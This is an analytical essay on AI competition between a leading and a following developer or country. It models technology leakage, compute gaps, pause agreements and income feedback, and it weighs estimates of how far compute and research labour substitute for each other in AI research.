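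A leader can also slow down without stopping. If its speed ν is at least a, the follower never overtakes it, and the capability gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. If ν is below a, the follower eventually gets ahead, unless the leader finishes first. In this model, leakage affects how far behind the follower is but not the condition for overtaking, because leakage has fallen to zero by the time the two are level. Their models are then equally good, and whichever puts more compute into research moves ahead.

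The lead in months is the settled gap divided by the leader's speed, (1 − a/ν)/δ, which cannot exceed 1/δ. In Gan's main scenario, 10.6% of the gap leaks each month, so at steady speeds the lead stays below 9.4 months however many chips the leader has. Beyond some point, more chips widen the leader's margin in capability but barely lengthen the lead in months.

### An implied compute gap of 58

The numbers in the main scenario come from judgments rather than measurements. Gan assumes that the leader is six months ahead and that the follower would take 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then calculates that, to fit them, leakage has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower's own research has to run at 0.131 times the leader's pace at the same capability and date. The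 leakage share is sensitive to the assumed lead. In the simpler constant-speed formula, it is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

If research pace grows with the square root of compute, a follower needs 0.131², or 1.7%, of the leader's compute to work at 0.131 of the leader's pace. Gan gives the 1.7% figure in an appendix. The leader would then have about 58 times as much compute as the follower, far above the ratios Parrack estimates between the United States and China, which are 9 for the countries as a whole and 3.5 for their leading labs. At a ratio of 7, the follower's own research would run at 1/√7, or 0.38, of the leader's pace.

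The table shows how the results change with the compute gap. The follower always starts six months behind. In every row except the last, the leakage rate is the one that lets the follower keep pace until the leader halts. The row for a gap of 7 and the last column follow from Gan's equations, and the other catch-up times are Gan's own.

| Compute gap | Follower's own research, as a fraction of the leader's pace | Share of initial progress from leakage | Months to catch a halted leader | Months if leakage stops at the halt |
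|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 | 20.3 |
| 13 | 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 47% | about 8 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | none | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | none | 4.4 | 4.4 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even without any leakage. It takes less than six months because the follower has twice the compute that the leader had at the start of the same stretch.

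In the table, leakage rises with the compute gap only because the lead is fixed at six months. If nothing leaked and compute doubled every six months, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would settle about 17 months behind, and one with a fifty-eighth would settle about 35 months behind. For the follower with a seventh of the compute to be only six months behind, about 6% of the capability gap has to leak each month.

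In the main scenario, a leader with 58 times the follower's compute could cut research from 50% of its compute to 0.86% and still stay ahead. With 7 times the compute, it needs about 7.1%, a seventh of the follower's 50% share. The smaller gap also changes who wins in another scenario, where both countries agree to halt for 36 months and the follower cheats from the first day. With the gap of 58, the follower passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule with all the compute it has accumulated and still finishes first, in month 39.6. With a gap of 7, the follower would have finished by month 33, even without leakage, while the leader was still paused.

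The pause scenarios also show that a lead can become less valuable even if it stays the same size. If both sides keep the agreement, their capabilities stay frozen while their compute keeps growing. A follower needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts cheating after one year, but only 5.7 months if it starts after two. In Gan's example, monitoring that both governments would willingly pay for deters cheating only until month 18.9. That date depends on what each side is assumed to gain, but catch-up time shrinks regardless.

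### Restricting chips or keeping secrets

A leader can try to slow the follower's own research, for instance with export controls, or to reduce leakage. In the main scenario, slowing the follower's own research by 25% extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the leakage rate extends it to 14.9. With square-root returns, slowing research by 25% requires a 44% cut in the follower's research compute. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as a lasting restriction on new chips might do, extends the catch-up time to 13.3 months.

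Gan derives a rule for small changes at constant speeds. Cutting the follower's own research by 1% adds 1% of the lead to the catch-up time, and cutting leakage by 1% adds 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, a 10% cut in either research or leakage adds about 0.6 months. With a compute gap of 7, the catch-up time is only 8 months, so 10% less leakage adds just 0.2 months, while 10% less compute slows the follower's research by 5% and adds 0.3. Secrecy looks most valuable in the 12-month scenario, where the compute gap is implausibly large, because that follower has little besides leakage to draw on.

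A more serious weakness of the equation is that it lets the follower benefit from leakage without using any compute. A country with hardly any chips would still close a tenth of the gap every month. In reality, a follower needs compute to train a model with a method it has learned, or to run a model it has stolen. Leakage should therefore depend on the follower's compute as well as on the gap, which would make a chip shortage more damaging than it is in the table.

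### How much leaks, and whether it will go on

Nobody has measured δ directly, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much developers have shared. Over the period it covers, training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, and shared improvements made compute 7.5 times as efficient. Technology specific to individual developers produced differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability, so companies evidently keep much of their know-how to themselves, at least for a while. The 61-fold difference is a maximum, not the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, but a ninth of it would almost make up for a sevenfold shortage of training compute. The paper still concludes that no developer is likely to keep a lead without access to fast-growing compute.

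When returns to compute diminish, shared progress can eventually narrow the leader's advantage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer that multiplies its compute by 3.6 every year with one that never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and from shared algorithms that multiply the value of their compute by 2.8 a year. The gap between their models' prediction errors widens at first, then narrows because each further increase in compute improves the leader's model less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument to proprietary progress, which slows the small developer's catch-up but doesn't prevent it in the long run as long as some progress remains shared.

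Measured in years, however, the small developer falls further and further behind. Counting only the two growth rates above, its effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year and the leader's about tenfold, so after ten years it reaches a level that the leader passed 5.5 years earlier. The last bit of accuracy that it lacks may be worth nothing for answering routine questions, but could be worth a great deal for AI research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* stresses that a new trick narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than its rival, since a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if the trick helps both equally.

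Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that returns increase. If output buys more AI labour, which produces more output, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose one country starts with twice another's output, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its output. The ratio of their outputs rises to 3 when the larger country is halfway to the date at which its output would become infinite, and to 11 when it is nine-tenths of the way. The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is that the leader's technology would leak to other countries. This can happen through distillation, through theft, or when buyers take physical products apart. OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph that showed performance rising with inference compute. Companies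 in the leading country would also compete to sell their technology abroad, so stopping leakage would take a large and coordinated government effort.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that automation will stop most leaks. Once AI systems do all the research, no human researchers know the secrets, no spy can join the team, and the company can keep its AI systems from revealing anything. A leader with better AI would also be harder to hack. If so, δ falls just when research speeds up, and past leakage is a poor guide to future leakage. The argument is plausible for gossip and staff moves, which depend on people. It is much weaker for customers who train on a model's outputs, because a company can't hide outputs that it sells.

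At the other extreme, δ could be very large. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan imagines that every lab publishes its findings at once. All labs then work from one shared frontier, and none can get ahead, however much it spends on research. Gan acknowledges that real publication is delayed and incomplete.

### Leads that feed on income

A country might also keep its lead by using AI more widely and investing the proceeds. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models this for RAND. The title refers to a state in which an early lead keeps widening the gap in income, until the follower can no longer restore the balance in any useful time. The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in technology, in deployment (how far AI does the economy's work) and in hardware, all as logarithms. Once the initial advantages have faded, the gaps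 change as follows:

change in technology gap = s₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = s₂ × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

change in hardware gap = s₃ × hardware gap + μ × income gap

If s₁ is negative, the technology gap tends to close through leakage and imitation, halving in about five years when s₁ is −0.14. If s₁ is positive, better technology speeds up its own improvement, as in recursive self-improvement, and the gap tends to widen. The coefficient β measures how much a country learns from using AI, ρ measures how much AI use increases as the technology improves, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. When the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, a further term holds deployment back.

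With plentiful hardware, all the gaps close if s₁ + s₂ is negative and s₁s₂ is greater than βρ. A lead can therefore keep growing even when s₁ and s₂ are both negative, if βρ is large enough. For example, if s₁ and s₂ are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, s₁s₂ is only 0.04 while βρ is 0.81, so the lead keeps growing. The leader then learns from its users faster than the follower learns from the leader, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel.

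A shortage of hardware can stop the flywheel, because the leader can no longer deploy AI as widely as it wants. But the leader can also spend its higher income on more hardware, deploy more AI and learn from that. With s₁ negative, this loop makes the gaps grow if βμ is greater than s₁(s₃ + μ). One of Sytsma's examples has all three s coefficients at −0.15, β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. With plentiful hardware the lead would keep growing, since 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. With scarce hardware it fades, since βμ is 0.01 and s₁(s₃ + μ) is 0.015. A worldwide chip shortage can hold back the leader, and it impedes the follower only if the leader reinvests enough. Slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the widening of the income gap but cannot prevent it when hardware is plentiful.

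Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with coefficients drawn from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. Depending on the settings, the gaps closed in 20 to 24% of runs, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62%. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. s₁ was positive in 96% of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap. Those runs took a median of about 10 years to reach it, and the fastest took three, according to Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The other 82 runs that reached it, nearly all driven by reinvestment in hardware, took a median of about 14.5 years.

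These percentages depend on the range chosen for s₁, so they are not probabilities. The simulations draw s₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes technology leads self-reinforcing in about 62% of draws before any other effect is counted. The upper limit comes from assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader. This calculation gives a difference between the two sides' growth rates, but the model uses it as a coefficient that multiplies the gap. The two are the same only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

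Leakage in Sytsma's model is also much weaker than in Gan's scenario. Gan's leakage rate of 10.6% a month closes 72% of a gap in a year, whereas the strongest value Sytsma tries, s₁ = −0.30, closes 26%. The comparison is loose because the two models measure technology differently. But with s₂ at −0.2, the flywheel requires βρ above 0.06 at Sytsma's strongest leakage and above about 0.26 at Gan's. Sytsma also notes that if the follower caught up faster as it fell further behind, the gap would become very large but stop growing.

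We can learn little from the RAND model about who has the best AI, because a follower could match the leader's models while its income fell far behind. In the model, hardware affects research only by allowing more deployment, and there is no experimental compute. The model is relevant to AI leads because of its loop from income to chips, which Cunningham and colleagues also describe. If that loop widened a gap of 7 to 20, Gan's follower would have to rely more on leakage.

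The follower's options also depend on why the lead is growing. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slows the leader's technology and restricts its hardware, starting once the income gap reaches fivefold. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases with a negative s₁ but only 12% of cases with a positive s₁.

### Building on the leader's newest model

Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the single-lab equation, has questioned whether recursive self-improvement favours the leader. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead, having spent far less on research because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

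This saving alone does not put the follower ahead. OpenAI also has GPT-8, has probably had it for longer, and has more chips to run it on. In Gan's model, access to GPT-8 closes most of the capability gap, but the follower then overtakes the leader only if it does more research. That could happen if the leader used most of its chips to serve customers or chose to slow down. Otherwise the follower benefits from the saving but still reaches GPT-9 after the leader.

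How much research a follower can do with a rented GPT-8 depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute. Rented AI researchers run on the leader's chips, so the follower gets labour without using its own inference compute. Its labour is then separate from its chips, as it was when people did the research. In Whitfill and Wu's function, a follower with a seventh of the leader's experimental compute needs more labour than the leader to match it, and if σ is too low, no amount is enough. Even if σ is high enough, the leader would have to sell its rival a larger research workforce than it uses itself.

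One reply to Whitfill is that companies will keep their best models for internal use and sell weaker ones, narrow ones or products made with AI. In Gan's model this lowers δ. But a leader that withholds GPT-8 gives up some income and deployment experience, and in the RAND model income and deployment are what make a lead grow. The more the leader relies on revenue to buy chips, the more it loses by withholding the model. It may also lose customers to a competitor that sells its best model.

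A milder measure is to limit how much outsiders can use the model. This works if automated research needs so much inference compute that a rival's orders stand out from those of ordinary customers. That depends on c/A, the compute that one automated researcher needs after allowing for better software. If c/A falls far enough, a rival can run a useful research team within an ordinary customer's quota. Whitfill also asked whether a company could legally or technically ban its model from helping competitors. The company would need to recognise competitors even when they buy through intermediaries.

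Limits on customers are useless against a follower that steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). But the follower has to run the stolen model on its own chips. With a compute gap of 7, its research then runs at 0.38 times the leader's speed. If both sides move at steady speeds and nothing else leaks, the leader is six months ahead again about ten months after the theft. A follower that could steal every new model as soon as it was finished would never be more than one generation behind, whatever the compute gap.

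## What lab budgets reveal about substitution

All of these models take σ as given. Economists usually estimate it from what firms buy. When one input gets cheaper, a firm that can easily swap inputs buys much more of it, while a firm that needs both in fixed proportions changes its purchases little. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers since the early 2010s, so AI labs' purchases should contain some information about σ. Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ from these purchases in 2025.

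### Compute per employee

Their method assumes that a lab picks the cheapest mix of experimental compute and staff that achieves a given amount of research. With the production function described earlier, this gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. σ is the slope of this line. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. At σ = 1, the lab uses ten times as much compute per researcher and splits its budget as before. At σ = 0.5, it uses only 3.2 times as much, so compute's share of the budget shrinks. At σ = 2, it uses 100 times as much, and compute takes up most of the budget.

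Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Eleven of them are of DeepMind. They took headcounts from the financial data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI's database of models, and compute prices from rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using. They compared each lab mainly with itself over time, so permanent differences between labs would not affect the result.

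The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is σ = 2.58, which means that a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per employee. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying data. Either way, the estimate is well above 1, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

### Opposite answers from the same budgets

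Whitfill and Wu's second estimate uses the version of their equation in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. As models grow, a lab needs more chips to run the same number of these experiments, so the equation also includes training compute. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and frontier experiments extreme complements.

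An invented example shows how the same budgets can give both a high and a low σ. Compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, while a lab increases its training compute and its research compute 1,000-fold and its staff 2.6-fold. Compute per employee rises 380-fold, so σ is 2.58. The result is different if we count frontier-sized experiments instead of compute. Each experiment now takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher. The lab still runs as many of them as before, so the number per employee falls only 2.6-fold despite the hundredfold price rise, and σ is about 0.2.

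In both calculations, the lab's spending on research compute has risen 38-fold relative to its spending on staff. A lab might spend this way because compute is a cheap substitute for staff, or because it needs experiments that keep getting more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu doubt the first version partly because adding training compute to the equation changes σ, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input. This test is weaker than it looks because they had no separate data on research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, so training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. Once it cancels, the equation only relates headcount to prices. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, a lab had about 1% more staff when wages were 10% higher relative to the price of compute. The second equation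 accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that fit is automatic because training compute is on both sides.

The number of frontier experiments also never changes in this dataset, because the ratio that defines it is a constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

### How fragile the estimates are

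The paper's appendix repeats both estimates with different data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
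| Recalculated compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but that is true only of the last column. In the other column, the estimate for the years since 2020, when labs were most like today's, is 1.49, with an error large enough to include values well below 1. With recalculated compute prices, the estimate itself is below 1.

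That second exception may be less damaging than it looks. In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill accepted that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the original prices understated how fast the cost of compute was falling. But better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the chips it already has, so if the price of compute is corrected for software, the quantity should be too. Applying the same correction to both moves σ towards 1 but not past it. If the 0.89 comes from correcting prices alone, and the trends were steady, correcting the quantities as well would bring the estimate back to roughly 1.5.

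The assumed third is a bigger problem. It comes from a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu's later accounting implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final training runs. The multiple is about seven at Z.ai and three to seven at MiniMax, depending on whether the calculation includes its video models.

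A wrong ratio does no harm to the first estimate if it is wrong by the same factor every year, because the constant absorbs it. A drifting ratio does. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the ratio of research compute to training compute may well have fallen. Suppose it fell tenfold in the invented example. Research compute then grew only 100-fold, and the raw-compute estimate drops from 2.6 to 1.6. The frontier-experiment estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Much of the gulf between the two results could therefore come from one missing data series. (If the ratio rose instead, the true values are even further apart.)

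The totals also look odd. At market prices, the dataset's figure for OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 comes to about $30 million, but the company spent about $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that even a large error leaves σ unchanged if it is unrelated to relative prices, but conceded that the mismatch should make people less certain of the estimates.

The pay data are reliable for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, because both published accounts. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites, and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. But AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, whose value has risen sharply. If total pay rose faster than salaries, the data understate how much more expensive labour became, and the true σ in the raw-compute version is lower than estimated.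 The headcounts also include sales and product staff, whom labs hired in large numbers after ChatGPT's release, and correcting for that would raise the estimate.

Simultaneity is harder to fix with better data. If researchers learn to make better use of compute, labs will pay them more and also give each of them more chips, even if the price of compute has no effect. Whitfill and Wu try to avoid this problem by using only the part of wage changes that follows local wages for skilled workers, which a single lab can hardly influence. The results barely change. However, local wages and compute per employee both rose for a decade while compute got cheaper. Over the same years, labs discovered how much larger models could do, which gave them a reason to buy more chips regardless of price. Data from four labs in a handful of cities can't separate these explanations, and four labs are also too few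 for reliable standard errors.

Even a perfect estimate would describe only human researchers. AI researchers may think faster or have better ideas, and labs have never been able to buy much of either. The method ignores these differences because it treats all labour as identical. Whitfill also agreed that σ may change over time. If it is above 1 now and falls later, a software explosion could start and then die out.

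Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, which calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". Cunningham and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute, which is where the two versions differ. They offer no new estimate of σ. The cheapest way they suggest to get one is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In October 2026, Tadepalli still cited the 2025 paper for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labour.

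### People and chips in company accounts

Some companies' spending is now public, which allows a cruder comparison of compute and staff costs without a regression. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Compute took 75% of the combined total at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. At Anthropic it took at least 59% in 2025, and the exact share is unclear because the accounts don't separate staff from other costs.

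OpenAI paid about $700 million in salaries in 2024. If salaries are 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, its staff cost $1.75 billion. It spent $5 billion on research and development compute, so compute made up 74% of the combined total, almost the same share as at the two Chinese companies.

Chinese labs probably pay more for chips relative to staff. If they paid twice as much, their predicted compute share would be about 49% with σ = 2.58 and 85% with σ = 0. The actual shares fit a σ near 1 better than either of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates. But this compares three companies in different years, and the price difference is a guess. Export controls may also have kept the Chinese companies from buying as much compute as they wanted.

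Budgets show substitutability only if labs choose their inputs freely and pay a constant price per unit. Whitfill accepts that they may not. Nvidia may give bulk discounts, and a company that doubles its staff every year has to spend time training new hires, so each additional researcher costs more than their salary. Labs also buy chips to attract customers or to prepare for automated research.

Since 2025, compute and research labour have become harder to tell apart in lab budgets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its compute bill for all of 2025. Some of this money buys inference compute that serves as research labour. To repeat Whitfill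 and Wu's regression on 2026 budgets, an economist would need to know how much, but labs do not publish that figure.

### The comparison with manufacturing

Without good data from AI labs, economists have looked to other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research is similar, the essay argues, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. It adds that, of all software fields, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. It also argues that decades of better programming tools have not led to explosive scientific progress. Epoch AI calls all this evidence low in quality and does not rule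 out a σ of 1 or more in AI research.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by working out what a low σ would imply. With equal weights and compute fixed at today's level, unlimited labour of unlimited intelligence could speed up AI software progress at most 6-fold at the manufacturing value of σ. Economists' estimates for various industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which corresponds to maximum speedups of 2 to 100. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with abundant thinking, from running smaller experiments to optimising every part of the system. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

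This is Davidson's most direct argument, but it derives σ from a hunch about the speedup that σ is supposed to predict. The conversion also leaves out the parallelisation penalty. A maximum speedup of 10 requires σ = 0.77 without the penalty and about 0.85 with Forethought's usual λ of 0.6. Anyone who shares his hunch should therefore put σ even higher than he does.

He also argues that manufacturing estimates measure the wrong kind of change. They cover periods in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many orders of magnitude. He is right that extrapolating that far is reckless, but the true ceiling could be lower as well as higher than the estimates imply. The objection also matters less for comparing two labs than for predicting an explosion, because a sevenfold difference in compute is not absurdly far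 outside the range of the factory data.

Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving them. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. If that is right, better people alone could achieve the maximum speedup that the manufacturing value allows, which is hard to believe. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and a follower may not benefit from the effect, since smarter automated researchers usually come from larger training runs.

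The bottleneck may also ease over time. Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, and the economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms need years to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. Perhaps they could redesign the work that quickly, but a lab would still have to test the new methods by running experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten.

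Davidson then questions whether compute is the true input, since better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. One objection is that only near-frontier experiments count. He answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of them, yet software progress hasn't slowed. The size of training runs has recently grown 4- to 5-fold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, so the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's chips could support falls by roughly a quarter each year. This is a good argument against σ near zero but a weaker one against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew. A few labs also came to control much more of the world's compute, so they may have been able to run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

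His last argument is that AI research can progress by several routes, and whichever needs the least compute will do. Perhaps small experiments are enough, or better tools around existing models. But the routes may not be independent. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, whose compute use adds up to the total. If each uses half and AI can improve only one, even cutting that one's compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress would be fast at first, then stall until somebody improved the other process.

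Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite limited compute at 10 to 40%. An explosion here means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Within his range for σ, compute shortages would have little effect early on but could become severe later.

### Eight orders of magnitude

Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people doing frontier research has grown by three or four. A production function with σ = 0.7 gives strange results for such a change. This objection to a low σ is separate from those based on factory data.

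Suppose that labour has grown 3,000-fold. If compute and labour matter equally today, the function implies that compute was so scarce relative to labour in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have increased research input by less than 1%. If the two inputs mattered equally in 2012 instead, doubling a lab's compute today would add less than 1%, and the companies now spending billions on chips would be wasting nearly all of that money. The function also predicts that compute's share of research budgets would shrink as chips got cheaper, but that share grew.

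These results make a σ of 0.7 hard to defend for raw compute, but they do not rule it out for near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed far less. If the number of experiments had stayed constant while effective labour grew tenfold, then at σ = 0.7 labour's contribution would have fallen from half to about 27%. Researchers would have become less valuable relative to experiments but still well worth hiring, which roughly matches labs' statements and the salaries they pay.

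A thought experiment gives some reason to doubt this version too. A company with all of OpenAI's chips but staff who think ten times more slowly would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI. It would then be a coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at exactly the speed of OpenAI's current staff. A defender of the low value has to reply that labs are close to the balance point because they hire until extra thinking and extra experiments are about equally worth buying.

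### Returns to software research

Budget shares can also help measure the return to research, without an estimate of σ from past prices. This return is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in effort as the average growth of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. At a return of 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency.

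For OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, rough figures are available. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the compute needed for a given language-model performance fell about threefold. Compute took between 59% and 75% of research spending, so two thirds is a reasonable weight. In continuous growth rates, the return is

1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

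This is close to 1, the threshold above which software could keep accelerating if all inputs grew with it. But in a software explosion, compute stays fixed and only labour grows. If σ = 1, only labour's third of research input grows, so the effective return drops to about 0.32. Estimates for language models that measure effort by the number of published papers have central values above 1, but these also fall below 1 when divided by three.

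The weight on compute matters as much as σ here. Raising it from a half to two thirds lowers φ + (1−γ)λ from 1.05 to 0.95 at Forethought's central values, so they no longer satisfy the condition for an explosion at σ = 1.

The growth of software is the least certain figure. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that recent progress was tenfold a year across all stages of development. That would double the return to about 2, but the threefold cut would still bring it below 1. Counting outside research would also raise the return, perhaps by more, because OpenAI builds on academic work whose inputs grow more slowly than its own. The threefold cut is wrong if better software makes experiments cheaper as fast as it makes AI researchers cheaper. A return below 1 is better for a follower, because its lag behind the leader can then stabilise.

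### What each value means for a follower

The earlier comparison of two labs gave compute and labour equal weight. The budgets suggest a weight of about two thirds for compute, which means a shortage of chips slows research more. The table assumes that people do the research, that the follower has a seventh of the leader's compute, and that both have the same software. The speeds use λ = 0.6.

| σ | Source of the value | Follower's research input with equal staff | Follower's research speed with equal staff | Labour needed to match the leader |
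|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Lab budgets, raw compute | 36% of the leader's | 54% of the leader's | 4 times the leader's |
| 1.49 | The same, since 2020 | 32% | 50% | 8 times |
| 1 | Forethought's usual assumption | 27% | 46% | 49 times |
| 0.89 | Recalculated compute prices | 26% | 45% | more than 500 times |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 23% | 42% | no amount suffices |

With equal staff, the follower works at about half the leader's speed, whichever row is right. The value of σ determines whether the follower can make up the difference with more labour. If σ is below about 0.83, the bottom of Davidson's range, no workforce is large enough to do so. Once each side runs automated researchers on its own chips, the follower lacks the extra labour whatever σ is.

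If σ is near zero, as in the frontier-experiment estimate, whether the follower can keep pace in software depends on the size of the models it trains. In the earlier example, a follower that trained models as large as the leader's could run only one frontier experiment for every 21 the leader ran. Its research would move at about 16% of the leader's speed, and extra researchers would not help. To keep pace, it would have to train smaller models than the leader.

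## What researchers and forecasters expect

Data on lab budgets are consistent with values of σ anywhere from zero to well above 1. Another way to learn about σ is to ask AI researchers how much faster they would work with far more help. Their answers are guesses about a situation none of them has been in, but they know better than most economists what their experiments need.

### A workforce 900 times as large

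*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at their company. Each copy would have that person's skills and think 30 times as fast, so research labour would rise 900-fold, while compute for training and experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

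The researchers thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. The table converts their answers into speed-ups. The last two columns give the amount of progress as the number of years it would take at the old pace.

| Researcher | A past project of their own | Three to five years of progress | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2 to 2.5 times (10 years), 3 times (30 years) |
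| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | no estimate |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps over 30 | no estimate | 20 times (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 times | 5 to 10 times |

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labour would not speed things up enormously. Another listed many possible improvements, from the model's architecture to the choice of data, but said the company would still need compute to test them.

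A follower with fewer chips has a longer backlog of experiments, but it can run any single small experiment as fast as the leader can. To the extent that waiting for results holds research back, the leader's extra chips help less than the ratio of their chip counts would imply.

The researchers disagreed widely about how much more the same compute could achieve with better thinking. Researcher 1 expected that running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible would speed them up by 5%, while Researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain. Estimates of the gain from setting better priorities between workers and teams ranged from 5% to somewhere between 10- and 100-fold. Part of the disagreement was about what small experiments can show. For instance, training on human feedback may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Large experiments also have less waste to remove,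 since researchers usually find the bugs in smaller trials first.

These speed-ups can be turned into rough values of σ. With equal weights on compute and labour and λ at 0.6, a twofold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a σ of about 0.63, and a 20-fold speed-up implies about 1.5. At the low value, no workforce could make up for a sevenfold compute gap. At the high value, a follower would need only about three times the leader's labour. So the interviews, like the budgets, leave open which side of 1 the answer lies on. (The conversion is loose, partly because the question covered all AI progress, including gains from larger training runs.)

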